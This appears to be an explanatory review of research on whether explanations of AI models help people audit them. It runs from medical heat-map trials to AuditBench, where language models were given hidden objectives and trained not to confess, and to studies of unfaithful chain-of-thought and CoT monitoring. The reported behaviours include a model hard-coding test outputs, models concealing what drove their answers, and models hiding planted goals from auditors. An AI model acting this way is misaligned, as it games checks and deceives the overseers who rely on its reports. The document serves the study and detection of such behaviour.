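The successful highlights showed people where to look in the articles, but they did not explain the model, because they gave no information about how it calculated its scores. In one example, the summary mentioned that volcanic flows had raised the rivers, a detail found in only one of the three articles. Highlighting the matching sentences marked this detail clearly, but SHAP did not.

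The task suited this method unusually well because Kim and colleagues had edited the summaries so that a detail like the rivers would identify the right article, and the method searched for sentences that resembled the summary. But choosing a good reviewer depends on expertise that may not appear in any matching sentence. The experiment is still a good reason to include methods like this as a baseline whenever researchers test an explanation, since a hospital or retailer could use one instead of the explanation.

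### Doctors and a deliberately biased model

In a much larger trial, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a flawed model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the design. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. A model rated the likelihood of each. Half the participants also saw heat maps of the regions that most influenced the model.

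Without the model, the clinicians were right about 73 percent of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps.

The researchers also trained biased models. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy still fell by about nine points when clinicians saw the heat maps, and the researchers concluded that the explanations did not mitigate the harm.

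This resembles the case of the pneumonia classifier that depends on a metal marker. To use the warning in the heat maps, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realize that bone cannot show pneumonia, and then diagnose the patient as if the model had given no rating. Many may not have suspected a problem, because Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67 percent of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased. The researchers thought that training might help, and that written explanations might work better than images.

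### Trials with positive results

Two recent trials did find that explanations improved diagnosis, and both used text. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 76 dermatologists could tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each dermatologist judged 16 images with an AI's diagnosis, then judged the same images with an explanation added. The explanation named a feature that dermatologists use to recognize melanoma and showed where it was on the skin. The AI had learned these features from dermatologists' annotations.

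Average accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent. The gain was statistically significant but amounts to less than half an additional correct image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Because the explanations always came second, some of the gain could come from seeing the same images twice. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors rarely remember individual medical images, but the evidence they cite comes from radiology, where the images are quite different. Showing half of the dermatologists the explanations first would have addressed this concern better.

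An earlier study by some of the same researchers found no significant gain in accuracy. Participants in that study saw every explanation the AI produced, including low-confidence ones, while those in the new study saw only the most confident. Showing fewer explanations may have helped, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger effect. The study randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and asked them to diagnose 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. One group worked alone. The other three each saw a different kind of output from GPT-4, by then an old language model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.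 Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

Better advice may account for some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for the correctness of the advice, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally correct in every format. They correctly point out that this removes cases where the advice made the most difference, but those are also the cases where the quality of the advice differed.

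When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment accepted its first suggestion 80 percent of the time with the list of five diagnoses, 30.4 percent with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 percent with the bare diagnosis. The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors, but their data support this only in comparison with the list, not with the bare diagnosis. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

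Other positive results are harder to credit to the explanation. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians predicted whether patients' lung cancer would stay under control. Their accuracy rose from 57 percent unaided to 65 percent with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. As in the study of anesthesiologists, this comparison can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so clinicians could improve just by agreeing with it.

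A systematic review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), rated only eight studies, or 15.7 percent, at low risk of bias. One of these tested non-experts, and another only surveyed clinicians' opinions. In a third, which measured what the explanations added, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heat map. The prediction significantly improved accuracy, but adding the heat map did not significantly improve it further.

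More medical trials could include fake explanations, as the fraud experiment did. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) shows that this is feasible, since it shuffled the explanations of recommended insulin doses in ten cases without telling the clinicians. However, its score combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so an explanation could raise the score just by making the clinician more confident.

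### One patient or the whole model

These experiments all measured decisions about single cases. None asked professionals whether a hospital or retailer should use the model at all. Jabbour's trial comes closest, because its heat maps revealed a flaw that would affect many patients, but the researchers scored only the diagnoses. A clinician who noticed the strange heat maps and distrusted the model but still misdiagnosed the patient would count as a failure, even though the same clinician might have given a purchasing committee the warning it needed.

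The fraud analysts noticed when something was wrong. They rated the available information much lower when the explanations were random or irrelevant than when they were real, and even lower than when they had no explanation, although the order data were just as complete. Noticing made no measurable difference to their decisions. A manager who collected such ratings over several hundred orders would still have a good reason to investigate, but the ratings alone would not show whether the fault was in the model or in the explanations. In this experiment, the poorly rated explanations were fake, and the model was the one the retailer used every day.

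## Searching for defects that were planted in a model

Researchers need models with known faults to test whether an explanation helps people judge a whole model, and the simplest way to get them is to plant the faults. They can then measure uplift by counting correct decisions. If 12 of 20 purchasing committees reject a marker-dependent classifier when given heat maps and 7 of 20 reject it without them, the uplift in detection is 25 percentage points. The test also needs a sound classifier, because a committee that rejected every model would catch every flaw.

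Researchers first ran experiments of this kind with image classifiers and more recently with language models.

### Dog breeds and their backgrounds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80 percent had some experience with machine learning. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the breed a classifier had assigned to each, and a heat map. They then rated whether the classifier was ready for customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

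One of the five dog-breed classifiers had no planted defect. Three gave wrong labels because the researchers had trained one on scrambled labels, reset the last layer of another, and tested the third on breeds that were not in its training data. The fifth had learned from photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas and snow for Great Pyrenees, so it could identify the breed from the background alone.

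Participants rejected the three classifiers with wrong labels, but mainly because of the labels. People can see that a beagle isn't a pug without a heat map. The background classifier is a better test of the maps because most of its labels were presumably right on photographs with the expected backgrounds.

| Mean rating (1 to 5) | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound classifier | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
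| Classifier that relied on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

When shown gradient or SmoothGrad maps, participants rated the flawed classifier 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than the sound one, so they noticed a difference. With integrated gradients, they rated it slightly higher than the sound one. For every kind of map, most participants said that the flawed classifier's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some participants still recommended selling the classifier.

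The study can't show how much the maps helped, because every participant had them. The photographs themselves were suspicious because every Chihuahua appeared in front of the same sky, so people without maps might have lowered their ratings too.

### Flaws that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added the missing control group and also tested whether it matters if the evaluator already suspects the flaw. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale. The researchers warned one group that a classifier might rely on an irrelevant signal and gave the other group no warning.

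Some participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept the user chooses, such as stripes, affects the output. A third group saw the training images that most influenced the output, and the control group saw only the predictions.

| Median rating | Sound, no warning | Flawed, no warning | Sound, with warning | Flawed, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
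| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning, although the median ratings are slightly more favorable to two of them. People who saw only predictions gave both classifiers a median rating of 4, while those shown SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the flawed one a 3. But a 3 is not a rejection, and an explanation that makes a buyer less enthusiastic without changing the purchase has no value in Guo's sense. Only TCAV combined with a warning lowered the median to 2. TCAV tests the concepts its user supplies, so someone has to suspect the signal first.

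The same study directly compared the heat maps of sound and flawed classifiers. The researchers stamped a hospital tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty and trained networks to estimate bone age. They counted a network as flawed if adding the tag to other X-rays moved more than 85 percent of them into the pre-puberty class, and as sound if none of the planted signals did so for more than 10 percent. Then they measured how closely each heat map resembled an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where identical pictures score 1.

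For plain gradients, the flawed network's maps scored 0.65 and the sound network's scored 0.56. On dog photographs the scores were 0.71 and 0.76, so the sound network looked more likely to be the flawed one. Maps may highlight a tag partly because it is conspicuous, so a committee whose heat maps highlight a marker should still cover or move the marker before rejecting the classifier. If none of the committee's own films has the marker, their heat maps cannot highlight it.

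Some explanation methods may do better. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares sound and flawed models with a different measure and argues that some explanations may reveal unsuspected signals.

### From the auditing game to AuditBench

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to please the program that scores a model's answers during training. Four teams who did not know the objective then searched for it, in what researchers call an *auditing game*. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were one of several techniques in the game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features.

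The game showed that people can find a hidden objective when they don't know what to look for. It could not measure how much SAEs contributed, because four teams and one model are too few to separate the effect of one technique from the effects of others. The teams couldn't play again because they knew the answer.

A larger test needs many faulty models and an investigator who doesn't remember earlier audits. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) had already called for a shared collection of deliberately faulty models. Sheshadri and colleagues built one for language models, and their investigator was an AI agent that starts every audit afresh.

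The collection has 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 planted behaviors. One model flatters every user. Another gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and a third subtly favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy. The researchers planted each behavior in some models with example conversations that demonstrate it, and in others with invented documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger version of that training.

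The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now old model. It could always chat with the target, and in most settings it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had to list ten guesses about the planted behavior. An audit succeeded if another language model judged that any of the guesses described that behavior. The investigator audited each model 16 times in every tool setting, for a total of 896 audits per setting.

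| Tool in addition to chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's next message, with prompts from a helper | 53.2% |
| Target continues an answer begun for it, with prompts from a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
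| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the target's activations, and the tools that do need it gave mixed results. Five of these raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent when the researchers had planted the behavior with documents and used the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference when the researchers had used example conversations and the milder training. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

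Even the best tool's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Having the model continue raw text led to success in 87 and 83 percent of audits of the two groups of models trained on documents. The overall rate was 58 percent, which implies about 31 percent for the models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behavior will probably produce similar text when given a document to continue, but an auditor can't count on a developer having written such documents.

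SAEs helped a lot with one document-trained model, which expresses skepticism about AI regulation when specific laws come up. The investigator found this bias in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE had shown features related to regulation and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. But SAEs provided little benefit on average for any of the four groups of models. Other tools also did better than the SAE in this case, with activation oracles succeeding in 14 of 16 audits and two of the prompting tools in 15.

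The success rates measure detection but not false alarms. Every target had a planted behavior, and nine wrong guesses did not lower the investigator's score. A purchasing committee also needs to know how often an investigator would report a defect in a sound model, which Adebayo's experiments could measure but AuditBench can't.

### Evidence that the investigator does not use

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behavior. This proxy evaluation poorly predicted how well the tools worked in the audits. Some tools that found good evidence did not help the investigator. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it.

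In two thirds of the audits that offered the plain version of text continuation, the investigator never used it. When it could begin the target's answer, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway. The helper model made up for much of this by generating many varied prompts automatically. Without a helper, the same tools were no better than chat, so the large advantage of the best tools came from pairing them with one.

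Tools could also distract the investigator from an approach that already worked. It found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits with chat alone, but in only 37 with summaries of automated test conversations, because it spent its effort on topics from the summaries and questioned the target about a third as often. The summaries did help it find another behavior, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 audits rather than 17. Steering toward honesty was more harmful, because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued.

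An ideal evaluator, as Guo and colleagues define it, can't do worse with more information because it can ignore whatever is useless. The drop from 35.5 to 22.3 percent with honesty steering shows that a real investigator can fall far short of that ideal. This is a good reason to measure uplift directly, since calculating how much information a tool provides could never give a negative result.

In other audits the investigator saw the evidence but did not form the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the outputs the tests expected. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint to someone who already knows the defect, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Another target became increasingly enthusiastic over the course of a conversation.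 The summaries described this plainly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

A person who knows the planted behavior will therefore overestimate how useful a tool's output is. Sheshadri and colleagues expect careful packaging to help less as investigators improve. This is plausible for failures where the investigator neglects a tool or misses a hint. It's less clear that a better investigator would avoid false confessions, because it would need some independent way to check them.

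### Asking the model for its reasons

The best tools in AuditBench worked by getting the target to write something revealing. This makes it hard to tell whether a tool that reads activations provides new information or only what an evaluator could learn by talking to the target. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that separates the two.

One experiment used 720 small language models trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. Each model followed its own hidden rule, which used between one and four of the facts. When asked for a reason, a third of the models gave their true rule and a third gave a false one. The remaining third had no training in giving reasons. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

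| What the investigator had besides ten decisions | No training in giving reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching, a gradient-based attribution | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's reasons were true, asking for them worked better than any tool that read the model's internals. When they were false or missing, relevance patching gave an uplift of about 4 to 5 points. That uplift grew to about 10 points when the investigator had only three decisions to learn from. SAEs and circuit tracing, which follows the steps of a computation through the network, gave no reliable benefit in any column.

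Zhong and colleagues also looked into why most of the tools failed. They measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on whether a fact was part of the hidden rule. The share was 56 percent for relevance patching and 2 percent for the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored. A model that decides based on a car's price still has to process its color, so a tool can correctly show that the model represents color and still mislead an investigator about what the decision depends on.

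An auditor should ask the model first and measure uplift from that baseline, but doesn't know in advance which column of the table a real model belongs in. The stated reasons added almost 9 points when true and subtracted about 2 when false, so they are most useful to an auditor who can test them on new cases.

### How the planting affects the result

All these results come from models altered on purpose, usually by further training on a narrow set of examples. Researchers call them *model organisms*, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. They are useful only if their planted defects resemble ones that a model might acquire by accident, and there is good evidence that many do not.

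Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 33 altered models and their originals on ordinary web text unrelated to the planted behavior. They averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 passages and translated it into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". An AI investigator given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

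Those figures show a large improvement, but much of it may come from how the defects were planted. Minder and colleagues suspect a kind of overfitting, in which a model trained only on documents about cakes becomes slightly biased toward cakes in every context. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace that this training left. A defect that a model acquired during broad training might leave no such trace.

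Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects whether a planted quirk can be found. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk 41 percent of the time on average, but only 11 percent of the time when the researchers had instead worked it into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real defect might arise. Another 96 models learned their quirks from the outputs of other models and were on average 2.5 times harder to read than those the researchers had trained directly.

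No training method consistently made the quirk easiest to read, and the ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. Mixing in ordinary text had no consistent effect either, making the quirk harder to read in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and leaving it about the same in four. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones. But a tool's score on a single planted model is weak evidence of the tool's quality, and Szablewski and colleagues reasonably recommend testing every tool on models made in several ways.

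They also found that the tools generally worked best when the investigator could compare the altered model with the original. A developer looking for the effects of its latest round of training can do this, but an outside auditor often can't. If a defect dates from a model's earliest training, there may be no version without it to compare against.

Planting a defect can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the defect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of Zhong's car-buying models and found that their conversation and reasoning had deteriorated. One model, trained to answer with a single word, gave no reason when asked for one. The researchers largely repaired the damage by retraining the models with a gentler method. This matters for the first column of Zhong's results because an investigator gains little from questioning a model that has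 lost the ability to answer, and any tool will look better when compared with such a weak baseline.

Wang and colleagues planted biases in 163 medical models. Some favored a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, some chose more aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose lower doses for Asian patients. An AI investigator did better on the racial bias with an SAE, a steering tool or a relative of the logit lens than with none of them. Steering made the investigator worse on the age bias, by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. The damage that planting did to the models' other abilities had no consistent effect. Models with the racial bias revealed more about it when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while models with the gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they suggest that careless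 planting can make a tool look better or worse than it is.

A model may rarely show the defect planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behavior in more than half of the relevant conversations and clearly more often than an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. The use of Qwen3-14B for comparison suggests that the tested models were the smaller versions that Sheshadri's team released alongside the Llama models, so the result may not affect the main findings. A benchmark should still include such a check, because an investigator can't be blamed for missing a behavior that the model rarely shows.

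Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool's failure to find planted defects is informative even if its success is not, since a tool that fails under favorable conditions is unlikely to work under harder ones. The argument is persuasive for tools that read traces of narrow training, because planting makes their job easier. It is weaker when planting has damaged the model, because the damage may have caused the failure. As for successes, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether uplift measured on planted behaviors carries over to those that arise naturally.

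## Predicting a language model's behavior from an explanation

Researchers can also test an explanation by checking whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next, which doesn't require planting anything in the model. Anyone who approves a language model has to make such predictions. For example, a hospital may test a language model on a few hundred questions before putting it on its advice line, but patients will ask thousands of others.

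### Counterfactual simulatability

*Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation helps an observer predict what the model would do with a changed input. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this idea into a test for explanations written by language models. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can. A reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation passes, even though penguins can't fly, because the test only checks whether the reader predicted the model's answer correctly.

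To run the test, the researcher only has to ask the model the new question, without knowing what happened inside the network. The test also prevents the explanation from revealing the answer, which LIME's explanations can do in forward simulation.

Chen and colleagues calculate two scores. *Precision* is the share of new questions on which the reader correctly predicts the model's answer, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so it is higher when the explanation covers more varied cases.

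On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80 percent. In one failure, GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there rarely eat pork. It then said pork belly would not be hard to find there. The first explanation was coherent and factually sound, so a reader would probably have rated it highly, but such ratings were almost uncorrelated with precision (about 0.02).

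The figure of 80 percent doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made the same predictions without them. A reader who knew only GPT-4's answer about the sandwich might have made the same guess about pork belly. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added this baseline. The 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4 percent of the time without its explanations and 63.4 percent with them. With about 700 predictions in each condition, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

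### Cues missing from the written reasoning

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) provided early evidence against trusting a model's written reasoning. Turpin, Michael and colleagues added cues, such as a suggested answer, to prompts, which changed the models' answers. The models' step-by-step reasoning did not mention the cues and interpreted the evidence selectively to support the new answer. Someone who read that reasoning would have wrongly predicted that the model would give the same answer without the cue.

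*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) tried to correct this fault through training. A model answered questions with and without cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". A second model read the first model's reasoning on the question with the cue and predicted its answer without the cue. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning until the prediction was right, and was then trained on the rewritten text.

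In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a donut that their husband was saving, and added that they thought it wasn't. The model originally agreed without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it wrote that it would normally call the act wrong but would adjust its answer to match the user's view. Its answer still followed the user's opinion, but an observer could now predict what it would have answered if the user had given no opinion. On one set of logic problems, the share of cue-driven answers that the second model detected rose from 12 to 87 percent, with a false alarm rate below 3 percent.

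The training did much less for ordinary questions. Hase and Potts report a gain of 35 points with cues and 2 points with varied follow-up questions that another model had written. These gains are on different scales, because the first combines detections with false alarms and the second is plain accuracy. The gap is still informative, because on two of the four datasets an observer who never saw the reasoning also improved, so the model's answers had become more predictable. Neither kind of training carried over to the other kind of question. Training on cues that argue for an answer also helped little with cues that argue against one, where the score rose only from 53 to 57. Training can apparently make a model better at reporting a familiar kind of influence without making its explanations much better in general.

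### Odd behavior in real conversations

A broader test needs behavior that nobody planted and whose causes researchers can verify. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a set of AI agents called CHIVE to find such cases. For their main tests, they took 4,714 prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and collected 30 responses to each from the model under study. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flagged surprising behavior that appeared in at least 30 percent of them. It also wrote a yes-or-no question that another model could use to count how often the behavior occurred.

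One prompt was a request for Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first parameter, rounds down, and adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses.

An AI investigator then edited the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collected 30 new responses each time. When it renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error rate fell to 1 in 30. When it named them "upper" and "lower", the rate was about 57 percent. The rate stayed at about 93 percent when the investigator showed the function without the surrounding code, so the rest of the code didn't cause the error. The investigator concluded that the model had followed parameter names that suggested a range instead of the arithmetic.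 A separate judge then rated how well the experiments supported the explanation, and the researchers kept investigations that scored at least 8 out of 10.

CHIVE uses the measured effects of the edits as its answer key, rather than these explanations, because some of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. CHIVE excludes claims about edits with effects between those thresholds. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about it is true. The false claims are difficult to spot because the investigator had thought those edits were worth trying.

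Another AI model, the predictor, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target's activations. The table shows the predictor's AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
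|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for a second target model, with more tool calls allowed, and without the filters that removed vague or confounded claims. This is strong evidence that these tools, used this way, do not help a capable observer predict the effect of an edit.

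The tools' outputs usually described both the feature the edit changed and the odd behavior, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for 3 of 479 true claims (0.6 percent). Vaguer hints were common, but they mostly repeated what the predictor could already see in the conversation.

Some hints were misleading. In one case, the user asked Gemma to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel. Gemma entered "xqc", the name of a famous streamer, which appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference. In fact, changing it stopped Gemma from entering "xqc". The predictor had got this right without the descriptions.

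Activation tools have done better at finding planted behaviors, and CHIVE gives a convincing reason. Narrow training leaves traces that stand out because they are unrelated to the prompt. When a parameter name causes an error, though, the cause is already in the prompt, and the auditor has to work out which of many visible details matters.

### Self-explanations of simple decisions

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found more favorable results for explanations that models write about their own answers. They argue that tests with planted cues are becoming uninformative because the cues mislead newer models less often. Their test uses records from seven public datasets, such as short descriptions of patients or employees. A model makes a yes-or-no decision about one record, such as whether the patient has heart disease, and explains it. Five other AI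 models then predict its decision about another real record that differs from the first in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a normalized gain of 30 percent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of records, every model's explanations improved prediction accuracy on average, with normalized gains of 11 to 37 percent, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

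Some explanations were badly misleading. For 5 to 15 percent of them, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove straight and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men again.

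Predictions may also fail because of random variation, since a model given the same input twice may produce different answers and explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that tests of faithfulness usually overlook this. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect for two models. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a normalized gain of 78 percent, while the model's explanations achieved 36 percent. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of that model's shortfall.

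They also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had made the same decision. The normalized gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points (from about 36 to 32 percent for the GPT-5 family). They take this difference as evidence that models have some private knowledge of themselves, which may be right. For an evaluator, it is more useful to know that about nine tenths of the benefit came from reasons an unrelated model could have supplied.

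### Task, baseline and observer

The CHIVE team also tested self-explanations and found that they helped predictors only after the team trained the models to explain themselves. The studies of self-explanations differ in several ways at once.

| Study | What the observer had to predict | What the observer saw without the explanation | Observer | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | The decision on a nearly identical record | The first record and decision | Five AI models, not the strongest available | 4 to 11 points more accurate |
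| Hong and Roth | The answer to a related question | The first question and answer | 28 people | 2 points more accurate, within chance |
| Hase and Potts, two datasets | The answer to a related question | The first question and answer | One AI model | 1.5 points more accurate before training, 2.4 to 3 after |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Whether an edit would change odd behavior | The whole conversation | Five AI models, from weak to strong | None before training; afterwards it helped the weak and misled the strong |

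Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. A patient record contains about ten facts, and a model's explanation of which ones were important gives a rule that applies to the next record. Mayne and colleagues found a normalized gain of 43 percent on diabetes records but only 6 percent on moral dilemmas. CHIVE, by contrast, specifically selects surprising behavior. If a function's parameter names cause a model to misread it, the model is unlikely to identify them as the cause, and if it could, it might not make the mistake.

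The baselines also differ. In Mayne's study, predictors without the explanation saw only the model's decision, so any reasons were new information. In CHIVE, they saw the model's full response, which often shows how the model approached the task.

The effect of the observer has the best evidence, because two studies gave the same explanations to weaker and stronger observers. In Hong and Roth's experiments with AI predictors, explanations improved the weaker predictor by about 30 points and the stronger one by about 15. Some of this gain may reflect willingness to guess, since predictors could decline to infer an answer. The CHIVE result is more worrying because explanations helped a weak predictor but made a strong one less accurate. Training had taught the models to give confident, specific accounts of what would change their behavior, and these were often wrong. The weak predictor still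 did better with them than with its own reading of the conversation, but a strong predictor such as Opus 4.8 could already predict well, and the false details misled it.

A developer who tests explanations on a weaker model could therefore conclude that they help, then give the explanations to a stronger auditing agent and make its judgments worse.

Asking a model a direct question worked better than asking it for an explanation. CHIVE trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behavior. The trained models improved on new conversations, including ones from a different source, and predicted about as well as Opus 4.8. But a Llama model trained on the same data about a Qwen model predicted Qwen's behavior as accurately as Qwen itself, so this experiment gave no evidence that Qwen has private knowledge of its own behavior.

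### Reading a model's reasoning to catch misbehavior

AI developers also use written reasoning to monitor models as they work. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads the chain of thought and looks for signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to cheat on a task. This is an easier use for an explanation than predicting behavior in general, because the reasoning can leave out a great deal and still be useful if it includes the plan.

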